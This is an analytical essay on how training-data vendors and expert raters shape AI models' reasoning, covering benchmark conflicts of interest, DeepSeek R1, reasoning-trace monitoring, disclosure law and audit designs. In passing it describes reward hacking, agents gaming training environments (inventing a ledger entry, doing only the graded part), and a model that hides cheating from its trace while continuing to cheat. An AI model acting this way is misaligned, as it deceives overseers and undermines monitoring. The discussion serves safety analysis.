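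Darby and Karni worried about repair shops that both say a part needs replacing and sell the replacement. A vendor that tests legal reasoning and sells legal data is in a similar position. A low score in law gives a developer a reason to buy the data, and the vendor already has lawyers who know what the test rewards. If the developer buys from that vendor, the vendor's idea of good legal reasoning could influence both the training and the test meant to show whether the training worked.

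A vendor could also sell data that resembles its own test. Humanity's Last Exam has a private set of questions, which can reveal whether a developer has tuned a model to the public ones. But Scale helped run the platform that collected the questions, so the private set is a safeguard only if Scale keeps it away from the staff who sell training data.

Having the same company on both sides is a real conflict of interest, but no public evidence shows that a vendor's commercial interests have changed a question or a score. The errors in Humanity's Last Exam aren't good evidence of this, because wrong answer keys lower every developer's score, and the prizes and short reviews explain the errors well enough. Scale AI also announced a bounty for people who reported major errors, which suggests it didn't want to keep them.

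The Nature paper's statement that its authors have no competing interests is hard to defend. The paper discloses that Scale funded the work and lists the Scale employees among its authors, but readers also need to know that Scale sells training data to developers whose models the exam ranks. Meta's 49% stake in Scale, bought after the first version of the exam came out, is another reason for a fuller statement.

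### What limits bad work

Vendors also have strong reasons to deliver good data. Most of Mercor's revenue comes from a few developers, so losing one would be very expensive. Suppose a vendor can save $1 million by skipping reviews on a contract, but would lose $10 million in future profit if the client found out and left. Skipping the reviews is profitable only if the chance of getting caught is below 10%. The chance is probably much higher for code that the client can run, but it may be lower for legal arguments that only another lawyer could fault.

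Developers try to catch bad data, and the pause in the contract cycle gives them time to see how a batch affects the model. If programming data makes a model worse at passing software tests, the developer can find out without judging the raters' work directly. Testing therefore lets the developer evaluate data that would be a credence good if the developer had to judge it by reading it.

This works much less well for open-ended tasks, because the developer may judge whether the model has improved using rubrics from the same vendor, or from experts with the same habits. The model Mahmoud and colleagues trained did better with judges who used the rubric but worse with judges who didn't. A developer that looked only at the rubric scores would have concluded that the data was working and might have ordered more. Testing a whole batch also shows only its average effect, so a few hundred bad judgments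 can go unnoticed among thousands of useful ones.

Models can help find wrong answer keys before training. Zhai and colleagues found a strong association between models' confidence in their answers and errors in the question or key. When several good models confidently agree on an answer that differs from the key, it makes sense to have an expert look again. But this will sometimes flag questions where the key is right and all the models are wrong, and those are the most valuable stumpers.

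A developer can also buy the same work from two vendors and compare the results. The comparison isn't fully independent, because many raters sign up with several platforms. Dzieza describes Mercor workers who apply to Handshake, Micro1 and Alignerr while they wait for their next project, so two vendors might sell a developer the opinions of the same people. Competition can also make the work worse. People who have managed data companies told Dzieza that new vendors often attract workers by treating them well, then let working conditions worsen as they compete for large contracts.

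Some vendors try to win business on quality rather than price. Surge advertises Supreme Court litigators and McKinsey principals, and Mercor's Foody has said that nothing matters more in this market than having phenomenal people and treating them incredibly well. Credentials are useful for advertising because a buyer can check them before signing a contract. But they are a limited guide to the quality of the finished work, since an excellent litigator who is rushed can still approve a bad argument. An error rate measured by an outside auditor would be more informative.

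*HLE-Verified* suggests roughly where such an audit would be practical. Among the items that failed the first check, reviewers reached a verdict on more than 96% of the answers in mathematics and in biology and medicine. In engineering, the humanities and social science, roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the answers remained uncertain. Part of this difference comes from the project's limited expertise and its cautious treatment of subjects with disputed conventions. The exam's organizers had chosen these short questions partly because the answers were supposed to be easy to verify, so a long legal memo or a business plan would usually be harder to check.

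Holmström and Milgrom suggest a partial remedy in which different people do the work that is easy to measure and the work that is hard to measure. A developer could pay one vendor per task and pay another a flat fee to judge a sample, without telling the second vendor who did the work. The second vendor would have no reason to hurry and nothing to gain from approving the data. It could still share the first vendor's blind spots, so the developer would need to choose auditors from outside the usual pool of raters.

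## How much of a leading model's reasoning still depends on vendors' judgments?

In mathematics and programming, a leading model's reasoning probably depends very little on whether a vendor's raters approve of its steps. Developers can train the model with verifiable rewards, so nobody has to read its reasoning. In law, medicine or business, someone still has to decide what counts as a good answer, and developers often pay a vendor's experts to do it.

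### Rewarding only the answer

The Chinese company DeepSeek showed that a model can learn to reason without anyone grading its steps. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an experimental model, R1-Zero, that made 16 attempts at each training question. A program rewarded an attempt if its final answer matched the known one or its code passed a set of tests. The only other reward was for putting the reasoning between two markers, separate from the answer. During training, the model's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It also started checking its own work and trying other approaches, though nobody had labeled those as good habits.

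DeepSeek left people out partly because it suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. An automatic check can protect unusual methods. In the problem about towers of cubes, it gives full credit for putting the leftover cube on top, however strange a rater might find that. But removing raters doesn't guarantee variety. *DyJR* found that models trained this way can still end up with fewer strategies than they started with.

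DeepSeek had also tried process reward models, which score individual reasoning steps, and abandoned them for reasons summarized in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026). In general reasoning, it is hard to define a single step and to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. Using a model to score steps can also lead to *reward hacking*, in which the model in training finds ways to score well without doing what the developer wanted, and retraining the scorer in response is expensive. Paying for better raters might help with judging steps, but it wouldn't stop the reward hacking.

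*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds that step rewards might keep a model from learning to correct itself. That fits the earlier finding that process reward models undervalue solutions that make a mistake and then fix it.

### Step labels without raters

A developer that still wants to score steps can do it without raters, as long as it knows the final answer. It has a model continue the solution many times from a given step and counts how often the continuations end correctly:

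$$\text{score of a step} = \frac{\text{continuations that reach the right answer}}{\text{continuations sampled}}$$

In the problem about a fraction equal to 2/5, the answer is 14. Suppose a model writes eight continuations from the correct line 5x = 6x − 14, and seven of them reach 14. That line scores 7/8, or about 0.88. If only one of eight continuations from the false line "x = 7" corrects the mistake and reaches 14, that line scores about 0.13. A process reward model can then learn from these scores instead of a rater's labels.

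With sampling, the label measures whether a step is useful to the model that continues from it, rather than whether a rater approves of it. A true step that takes pencil and paper to check can get a perfect score, so OpenAI's 30-second rule no longer matters. But a false step can also get a perfect score. If a model simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the sixes, nearly every continuation will report the correct answer, 1/4, and the false step will get a high score.

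Sampling can also bring back a preference for familiar methods. If the model often fails to finish the problem after putting the leftover cube on top, only two of eight continuations might reach the right total, compared with seven for the textbook method. The clever step would then score 0.25 because the model is bad at using it. Eight continuations also give a rough estimate, typically off by about 18 percentage points for a step that really leads to the right answer half the time. A developer can reduce that error by sampling more continuations, but it can't use the method at all for a legal memo with no agreed answer.

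### People in DeepSeek's training

DeepSeek didn't need vendors for most of its answer keys either. Its math questions came from exams and competitions. Many of its programming problems came from two public contest sites that keep their tests private, so DeepSeek had a model write new ones. It discarded any tests that correct programs failed, and kept sets that caught errors in incorrect programs. People wrote the original problems and programs, but not to a vendor's instructions.

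The need for an automatic check restricted what the model practiced. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of its training questions because their correctness was too hard to determine. Proof checkers, programs that verify proofs written in a formal language, have since narrowed that gap. DeepSeek's science questions were multiple choice with four to eight options, so a model that guessed would sometimes earn the full reward.

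DeepSeek brought people back into the process because R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and mixed English and Chinese. Other reasoning models have similar problems, which *Will Chains of Thought Stay Readable for Long?*, an article in The Information, attributes to training that encourages whatever trace produces correct answers. For the public model, R1, DeepSeek had human annotators rewrite some of R1-Zero's traces in a more conversational style. A language model rewrote more traces using those as examples, people checked the results, and R1 learned from them before its main training.

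DeepSeek preferred traces that began with an attempt to understand the problem, were written in the first person, and included reflection and checking. Its reasons were mostly commercial, since users find such reasoning more engaging, and it acknowledged that the style might lead users to trust the model more than they should. It also rewarded R1 for keeping its trace in one language, which slightly reduced performance. So even in the best-known case of reasoning trained without human step labels, people shaped how the reasoning reads, but DeepSeek chose the style, regardless of who employed the annotators.

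### Keeping graders away from the trace

Some developers have another reason not to reward private reasoning traces by anyone's standard of good reasoning, including a vendor's. A model rewarded for traces that look sensible may learn to write them regardless of what it is doing, and the developer would then lose a way to catch bad behavior.

Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to the system card, or test report, for Claude Opus 4.5 to clarify that it still did not train on the model's traces. In April 2026, its risk report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, described two exceptions. Anthropic had used tools with access to earlier models' traces to filter some of the examples the model was trained to imitate. A technical error had also given the code that calculates rewards access to traces in about 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes. The affected episodes involved operating a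 computer through its screen, office tasks, and a small set of science and mathematics problems.

In some of those episodes, the code included preference models, which learn from judgments about which of two answers is better. If those judgments favored a certain kind of argument, that preference could have affected the traces directly. Developers buy a lot of expert judgment about office work. Anthropic didn't know whether the error had a significant effect on the model's reasoning. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

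The safety research group Redwood Research responded with *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* ("CoT" means *chain of thought*, or reasoning trace). In the same post, it congratulated OpenAI for "seemingly succeeding" in avoiding the problem. OpenAI then found it had made a similar mistake. According to Redwood's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, models that graded some of OpenAI's training could read the traces. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored at most 1.5% of the attempts. OpenAI found that seeing the traces made no measurable difference to the grades, and its measure of how informative the traces were stayed fairly constant. Redwood mostly agreed that the damage was probably small, but pointed out that these tests could miss a grader that marked down only rare,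 alarming remarks.

In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI still calls preserving its ability to monitor reasoning traces a core goal of its research. DeepSeek took a different approach with R1. It judged helpfulness only on the summary shown to the user, to interfere less with the reasoning, but judged harmlessness on the whole response, including the trace.

This seems to reverse Lightman and colleagues' 2023 argument that it is safer to reward steps that people endorse. The two positions are compatible if the graded steps are part of the solution the model presents and its reasoning trace stays private. But then raters are approving the model's explanation, which may differ from the reasoning it used to find the answer.

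### How a graded answer reaches the trace

Keeping graders away from the trace doesn't stop training from changing it. In GRPO, which DeepSeek used, an attempt's advantage applies to everything the model wrote. The probability of an attempt has two parts:

$$\log p(\text{attempt}) = \log p(\text{trace}) + \log p(\text{answer given trace})$$

Training makes both the trace and the answer more likely when the advantage is positive, and less likely when it is negative. In the valuation example, a correct answer based on similar companies got a negative advantage because the rubric favored discounted cash flow. If the trace had included the thought that comparing similar companies was the better way to value this business, training would make that thought less likely too, even though no grader had read it.

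A vendor's standard can affect a model's private reasoning if it affects which answers score well. But a careful trace and a lucky one get the same score if they lead to the same answer. Training on a rubric may therefore teach a model which methods and conclusions to prefer, while having much less effect on whether it reaches them through honest reasoning.

*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) calls this kind of indirect effect "feedback spillover." Penalizing something in the answer can also remove it from the trace, because it tends to appear in both or because the same model weights produce the answer and the trace. For example, a model penalized for mentioning cheating in its answers may stop mentioning it in its traces but keep cheating. Redwood thinks spillover could easily matter more than the small amount of accidental grading at OpenAI.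 But this research is about whether traces reveal misbehavior and doesn't measure how far a lawyer's or banker's preferences spread from answers into traces, so the valuation example is inferred from how the training works.

Preferences can also pass from one model to the next, because OpenAI sometimes trains models on the outputs of earlier ones, according to Redwood. A habit that began with a vendor's instructions could therefore persist after the developer stops buying the data, though it would be mixed with everything else the newer model learned. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning and model-written data can both increase a model's control over what its traces contain. Partly for this reason, the researchers expect traces to become harder to monitor as models improve. If they are right, it will also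 become harder to tell from a trace which standards a model has learned.

### What Google says about its raters

Google denies that the ratings it buys directly affect its models. The company described the ratings as "one of many aggregated data points" in a Guardian article reprinted in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025).

The raters' accounts don't disprove Google's denial. One rater described reading two responses to a prompt and choosing the one that fit the guidelines better. A developer can train a reward model on such choices or use them only to compare two versions of a product. The same rater said she and her colleagues had no idea how Google used their work.

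If the statement is accurate, the ratings can shape reasoning much less than training data could. Suppose Google uses them to pick the best of eight versions of a model. That choice carries no more information than the answers to three yes-or-no questions, whereas DeepSeek's reward model for helpfulness was trained on 66,000 comparisons between answers.

However, Google's statement covers only ratings. GlobalLogic's "super raters" also rewrote Gemini's answers, and one worker told the Guardian that she entered information into the model on subjects such as health and finance. Google did not explain in the statement what it did with that material.

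### What experts still supply

Experts have the most influence on questions that no program can grade. The Information reports in *Will DeepSeek Hurt Scale AI's Business Model?* that OpenAI paid at least 300 people $100 an hour to answer PhD-level questions, which took about two hours each. One question asked biologists to compare laboratory methods for measuring how variants in regulatory DNA affect gene activity, and to suggest the best method for testing thousands of variants on a budget of under $50,000.

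A program could check whether an answer mentions a particular method or stays within the budget, but the recommendation is a matter of judgment, and two good biologists might disagree about it. OpenAI used the answers to help its models handle similar questions, so the models learned from each expert's $200 answer what a sensible tradeoff looks like. The experts therefore influenced the models' reasoning, whether or not anyone graded a trace.

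Tasks that a program grades also depend on judgment. Developers train agents in *environments*, practice settings such as a simulated office with files and software, where a program checks the finished work. Suppose an agent must reconcile a company's accounts, and the program checks whether the two totals match. An agent that finds the missing invoice passes, but so does one that invents an entry to cover the difference. If the program also requires a document behind every entry, only the first agent passes. Whoever builds the environment chooses what to check, so a vendor that builds one may be deciding what counts as honest bookkeeping, even if it never writes a rule about reasoning.

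Developers inspect their training environments. Anthropic checks them before training for ways to earn the reward without doing the task, and for rewards that don't match the instructions. It found and fixed numerous problems before training Mythos Preview, but didn't catch every faulty environment in time. Its monitoring during training also had trouble spotting some ways of gaming the reward. In a test with realistic examples, the monitoring didn't reliably detect when a model completed only the graded part of a task.

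### Models in place of experts

A developer can also replace human judges with a language model. DeepSeek produced its helpfulness data by having DeepSeek-V3 compare each pair of answers four times, with the order shuffled so that position wouldn't affect the result. It kept the pairs with a clear difference in score. For harder subjects, replacement has worked best when an expert has already supplied a good answer. In Gunjal and colleagues' medical experiment, rubrics that a model wrote from reference answers did about as well as rubrics written by physicians.

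Models do much worse when they have to supply the expert judgment themselves. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers had scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. The test kept only judgments that the researchers felt strongly confident about and pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs.

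The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. With so few pairs, each model's result is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, so 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. The 77% is also approximate, because it combines scores that different people gave to the two proposals in a pair. In the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

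Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions. When both proposals answered the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how well each one answered it, and perhaps too little to whether the research was worth doing.

Asking more models wouldn't necessarily help. If nine graders were each right 60% of the time and made their mistakes independently, a majority vote would be right about 73% of the time, close to the researchers' accuracy. But nine copies of the same model would tend to make the same mistakes, so their vote might be hardly more accurate than one copy's.

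Baig and colleagues' labeling method also suggests that getting good expert judgment takes extra work. Having researchers discuss the proposals and keeping only confident judgments raised estimated agreement from 53% to 68%. Agreement was measured between researchers who had taken part in different discussions, so the gain can't come simply from one person giving in to another, as GlobalLogic's raters described. Some of the original disagreements came from misreading a proposal, which a conversation can fix. A vendor that pays for one quick opinion per task won't get that benefit.

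Judging research proposals is unusually hard because it involves predicting what an unfinished project will achieve. Models may already be good enough to grade more routine professional work. Even then, a model's grading standards come partly from its instructions and partly from its training, which may have included ratings from the same vendors it now replaces. DeepSeek instructed its grader to write its own answer first and compare both candidate answers with it. That is a sensible way to catch errors, but it could count against an answer that takes a different approach. The risk was small in DeepSeek's case because the questions didn't test reasoning.

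*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) points out that a rubric's wording and format can change the scores a model gives. It also describes systems in which models revise the grading criteria during training. These systems need fewer experts, but the criteria can drift, and the model and its grader can reinforce each other's mistakes. A developer would need fresh human judgments to notice these problems.

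### Differences between domains

Vendors probably have the most influence in professional work, because developers can't easily check the answers and may not employ people who can. Open-ended advice is even harder to check, but it requires less specialized knowledge, so a developer can write its own principles and have a model apply them. These are rough estimates for leading models as a group, and practices differ between developers.

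| Domain | What usually determines the reward | Where people's standards come in | Likely dependence on vendors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and code | Known answers, software tests and proof checkers | Choice of problems, answer keys, tests, style of starter traces | Low for judging steps, higher for supplying new, difficult problems |
| Professional work, such as law, medicine and finance | Rubrics and reference answers, with automatic checks for some facts and figures | Choice of tasks, model answers, rubrics, practice environments | High, especially for methods and conclusions that appear in the answer |
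| Open-ended advice | Preferences between answers, or written principles that a model applies | Raters' tastes, the developer's principles, the grading model's own training | Varies, and is low where developers write the principles and models do the grading |

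## Can outsiders find out which reasoning was rewarded, and who could change it?

Outsiders usually can't find out what reasoning a developer rewarded, because the developer, the vendor and the raters each have part of the information and publish very little of it. The developer knows what it ordered and which data it used. The vendor knows how its managers answered raters' questions. A rater knows how one part of a project worked in practice, but may not know who the client is and has often signed a nondisclosure agreement.

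Suppose a model nearly always values companies by discounted cash flow. That method may have produced the best valuations when the developer tested it. The client's rubric may have required it, or a manager at the vendor may have told raters to reject other methods because they take longer to check. The model may also have learned the habit from finance textbooks before any rater saw its work. The valuations could look the same in every case, so testing the finished model won't reveal the cause. An outsider would also need the instructions, a record of what managers told raters, and the dates when either changed. Even the developer may not have a record of what the managers said.

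### Published principles and working instructions

Some developers publish a good deal about how they want their models to behave. OpenAI's Model Spec is a long public document that covers many topics, including whose instructions a model should follow when they conflict. When OpenAI released the first version in 2024, it planned to use it to guide the people who rate its models' answers. OpenAI wants its models to avoid reasoning errors and be open about uncertainty, which hardly anyone would object to.

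Raters need much more specific instructions than that, so a developer could publish its principles in full and still leave outsiders unaware of the rules that decide borderline cases. Nobody could work out PRM800K's pencil-and-paper rule, for example, from a general principle about avoiding errors. PRM800K is older than the Model Spec, so this isn't a case of OpenAI ignoring its own principles.

Developers disclose much more about their principles for model behavior than about their data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators. OpenAI met three of the four indicators on its policy for model behavior but only one of the 12 on how it acquires data, and that one concerned its web crawler. Anthropic met all four on behavior and three of the 12 on data. The 13 companies averaged 67% on behavior and 31%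 on data.

Three of the 12 data indicators concern work by people. To meet them, a developer has to name its five largest sources of new human-made data, disclose the instructions it gave those sources, and describe the workers' pay, locations and protections. OpenAI scored zero on all three for its model o3, according to the *OpenAI Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, which helps run the index. Midjourney, Mistral and xAI met none of the 12 data indicators, while IBM met all of them.

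A developer could get full marks without revealing what raters had to do. If a vendor manages the raters, the developer only has to disclose what it told the vendor, so the answers managers give in chat channels can stay hidden. Scorers also generally award the point if a developer explains that a contract prevents disclosure.

Anthropic got credit for listing the ways it acquires data. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes its statement that Claude 4's training data included material from "data-labeling services and paid contractors". This confirms that vendors contributed, but not which ones or what they told their raters.

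The average overall score in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) was about 41, down from 58 in 2024. Stricter indicators probably explain some of the drop, but companies also cooperated less. In 2025, 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74% the year before.

### What the law requires

*California Assembly Bill 2013* (2024) now requires developers to publish some information about their training data. It counts fine-tuning as training, so it should cover data from raters. The bill created *Civil Code section 3111*, under which a developer must post a "high-level summary of the datasets used in the development" of its system. The summary must describe "the types of labels used" in any dataset that has labels.

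For PRM800K, a developer could probably comply by stating that people rated steps in mathematical solutions as positive, negative or neutral. It wouldn't have to mention the pencil-and-paper rule, so the instructions seem to fall outside the law. The summary must also give the sources or owners of the datasets, which might lead some developers to name their vendors. But the law doesn't define "high-level" and has no compliance mechanism, as the lawyer Warrington Parker points out in *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026*.

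The European Union's AI Act has separate requirements for what developers tell the public and what they tell regulators. Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to publish "a sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training". They must also keep technical documentation and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. Annex XI lists what that documentation must include, such as "what the model is designed to optimise for" and "how the data was obtained and selected".

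A description of what raters reward would fit reasonably well under those headings, but Annex XI doesn't specifically require the instructions raters receive. Annex IV, which covers AI systems the Act classifies as high-risk, explicitly mentions "labelling procedures". The AI Office can request further information to check a developer's compliance, so it could probably obtain a set of instructions if it had a reason to, but it would have to protect any trade secrets in them.

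The public summaries are mostly useful to people who want to know where the data came from. Google (2026) describes its web crawlers in its summary for Gemini, and confirms in the one for Gemma 4 that it trains AI models on users' chats with its Gemini apps. A publisher could learn from the crawler description whether Google might have collected its articles, but readers can't tell from either summary why Gemini tends to use one method of valuing a company rather than another.

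Wan and colleagues expect the Act to improve transparency about training data, although it requires little public disclosure from developers. The Act's voluntary code of practice encourages developers to consider publishing parts of their technical documentation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had signed the code by late 2025, but Meta hadn't.

### Reasons for secrecy

Instructions are valuable because they record what a developer has learned about getting useful data. A rival can hire its own chemists, but it may need months of trial and error to learn what to ask them. Vendors guard information about their customers for similar reasons. In September 2025, Scale AI sued Mercor, alleging that a former Scale executive had taken more than 100 confidential documents to his new employer. Axios' *Scale AI sues rival "unicorn" Mercor* (2025) reports that the documents included strategies for a large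 customer.

In March 2026, hackers planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free program that many companies use to connect their software to AI models. The infected versions were available for only about 40 minutes, but Mercor was among the thousands of companies affected. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that the hackers took about four terabytes of data from Mercor, including source code, recorded interviews and identity documents. Meta suspended its work with Mercor indefinitely. OpenAI investigated but kept its projects running.

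The Next Web adds that the breach may have exposed labeling protocols and the criteria that AI companies use to select data. This is less certain than the loss of personal data, as *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) describes the reports about customers' datasets and projects as unconfirmed. However, the samples that the hackers posted appeared to include Slack data. Mercor's managers use Slack to answer raters' questions, so that data could easily have included some interpretations of clients' rules.

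The breach shows that developers have secrets to protect, and that those secrets are hard to keep when competing developers use the same vendor. Thousands of temporary workers may read the instructions for a large project, and Scale AI left some of its files open to anyone with the link. A determined competitor may therefore be more likely to see the instructions than an outside researcher who wants to check them.

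Developers also have to prevent cheating, which is a good reason to keep current gold answers and rubrics private. It is a much weaker reason to hide a general rule that every rater has to know, or instructions that a developer stopped using a year ago.

Google gives security as another reason. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* quotes the company's warning that "granular reporting of training dataset details" can create vulnerabilities. That makes sense for a list of websites, where an attacker could plant false material. It is harder to see how an attacker would use a rule about when a proof needs more explanation.

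### Opening up the record

Publishing old instructions would be the simplest improvement. People can argue about the pencil-and-paper rule only because OpenAI released it with PRM800K. If developers published their instructions a year after replacing them, lawyers and doctors could object to rules that exclude sound methods in their fields, and developers could correct the next version. But outsiders still wouldn't know how managers interpreted the rules or which ones they enforced.

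An independent auditor could find out how often a vendor, rather than its client, decides which reasoning gets rewarded. The auditor might take 100 judgments that the vendor's reviewers had overturned and trace each reversal to the client's written instructions, a manager's answer or the reviewer's own opinion. If 30 reversals were based only on a manager's answer, that would be direct evidence of how often the vendor makes the rules. The auditor could publish the count and keep the documents confidential. This seems to be the best way to inform outsiders, as long as someone other than the vendor chooses the auditor and the sample.

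Developers could also tag every label with the vendor that supplied it and the version of the instructions used to make it. Mercor already advises its clients to record the version. If a reward model rejected valid proofs, the developer could retrain it without one vendor's labels, or without those made under one version, and see whether the problem went away. Retraining a small reward model is fairly cheap, but retraining a leading model each time would cost far too much. The tags would also help little once a newer model had learned from an older model's outputs, because those outputs mix the effects of many labels.

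### A two-vendor test

A developer that sends the same items to two vendors can see where their judgments differ, but not whether the instructions or the vendors caused the difference. To separate these causes, it could have both vendors judge the items under each of two sets of instructions.

Suppose the developer has 2,000 proofs to grade. The strict instructions tell raters to reject any step they can't check in 30 seconds, while the open instructions give them more time and tell them to accept any valid step. Each vendor divides its raters at random into two groups that can't discuss the work with each other, and each group gets one set of instructions. All four groups grade the same proofs. The developer then trains four copies of a reward model, one on each group's labels, and tests them on 400 new solutions that are valid but unusual. With invented numbers, the reward models might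 approve these shares of the solutions:

| | Strict instructions | Open instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor A | 40% | 70% |
| Vendor B | 30% | 40% |

Changing the instructions raises approval by 30 percentage points at Vendor A and 10 at Vendor B, or 20 on average. Changing from Vendor A to Vendor B lowers it by 10 points under the strict instructions and 30 under the open ones, which also averages 20. The *interaction* measures how differently the two vendors respond to the same change in instructions:

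$$(70 - 40) - (40 - 30) = 20 \text{ percentage points}$$

In this example, the interaction would be the most useful result. It would suggest that Vendor B's reviewers kept rejecting unusual proofs after the client stopped asking them to. A developer that worked only with Vendor B might wrongly conclude that the instructions had little effect.

With 400 test solutions, chance would typically shift each share by about 2.5 points and the interaction by about 5, so an interaction of 20 points would be easy to distinguish from chance, but one of 5 wouldn't. Training is also partly random, so the developer should train each reward model several times. It should also compare two groups of raters who work at the same vendor under the same instructions. If those groups' reward models differ by 15 points, a 20-point difference between vendors is much weaker evidence of a vendor effect.

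The last step would be to train a copy of the same language model with each reward model and compare how the copies solve new problems. The copies might be almost identical even if the labels differed a lot, because the language model would already have learned many methods in earlier training. That result would be good evidence that vendors have less influence than their disagreements suggest. If one copy nearly always used textbook methods and another didn't, the labels would be the likely cause.

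Paying raters $5 to $10 for each of the 8,000 gradings would cost $40,000 to $80,000, before the vendors' fees. The same test with legal memos would cost about $1.6 million if lawyers spent half an hour on each at $400 an hour. The vendors shouldn't know they are being tested, since they might assign their best people to the work. The developer would also want to exclude raters who work for both vendors, because they would make the two look more alike than they are.

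A university could run the mathematics version of the test with an openly available model and no help from a leading developer. The results would show how much vendors can affect a model's reasoning, but not how much they affected any particular commercial model. That model's developer would have to run the test on its own data to find out.

### Letting raters object

Raters are often the first to notice a bad rule, but they usually have no safe way to challenge it. A vendor could let them dispute a gold answer and have a second expert decide without knowing which rater disputed it. The vendor would need to pay raters for the time they spend on disputes and leave the disputed answer out of their scores until the expert decides. Scale AI's bounty for errors in Humanity's Last Exam was similar.

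Vendors could find many doubtful gold answers without waiting for complaints. Suppose 20 raters who normally match 90% of the gold answers see the same test question, and 14 disagree with its gold answer, when about two would be typical. A tricky question may have misled the raters, or the gold answer may be wrong, so an expert should review the question before the vendor removes anyone over it.

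European raters may already have a legal right to some of this information. Euronews' *Why should Big Tech know what you're working on?* (2026) covers the privacy group noyb's complaints about how much Scale AI can see of its workers. Data protection law also lets people request the personal data a company holds about them. In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an exam candidate's answers and the examiner's comments on them are the candidate's personal data, but the exam questions are not. By the same logic, a rater could probably demand to see a reviewer's comments on rejected work, but not the gold answers to hidden tests.

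Some former raters sued Scale AI in California in December 2024 and Surge AI in May 2025, alleging that the companies had wrongly classified them as independent contractors. Under California law, a company that hires an independent contractor has to show, among other things, that the worker is free from its control and direction in doing the work.

Vendors' quality controls make it harder to show that raters are independent contractors. A company that sets detailed rules, limits the time for each task, and removes raters who depart from its gold answers seems to control much of how they work. The company could reply that any customer may check finished work against a specification, and that raters choose when to work and which tasks to take. The first argument is stronger for a vendor that only inspects finished work than for one that also monitors raters' screens.

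Mercor also faces at least seven class actions filed after a data breach, according to OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that Mercor collected, monitored and shared workers' data in ways that broke privacy and labor laws. These claims are mainly about data rather than employment status, but evidence of close monitoring could also matter in a dispute about who controls the work.

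Lawsuits over whether workers are employees or contractors could reveal some of what vendors keep secret. To prove that a vendor controlled the work, the workers' lawyers can demand instructions, chat messages and records of workers being removed. But courts often let companies keep trade secrets sealed, and a settlement can end a case before much becomes public.

A win for the workers would change how vendors pay people more than it would change what counts as good reasoning. California employers have to pay for all the time an employee works, so the rater who needs 30 minutes to check a proof with a 15-minute target would earn $10 instead of $5, and would no longer lose money by checking every line. The vendor might still remove raters for being slow.

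Employment status also affects whether raters can bargain as a group. US federal labor law protects employees who form a union but excludes independent contractors. Its test for who counts as an employee differs from California's, so a California court ruling that raters are employees wouldn't settle whether federal law protects them. Raters who are already employees, such as many of those at GlobalLogic, are in a better position to negotiate longer time limits, or a rule that the company must give a reason before removing someone and let a neutral person review the decision.

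A union probably couldn't make an employer bargain over whether a rubric requires discounted cash flow, because US employers only have to bargain over pay, hours and working conditions. But raters with some protection against removal could tell the client that a rule was making them reject good arguments, instead of quietly following it to keep their jobs.
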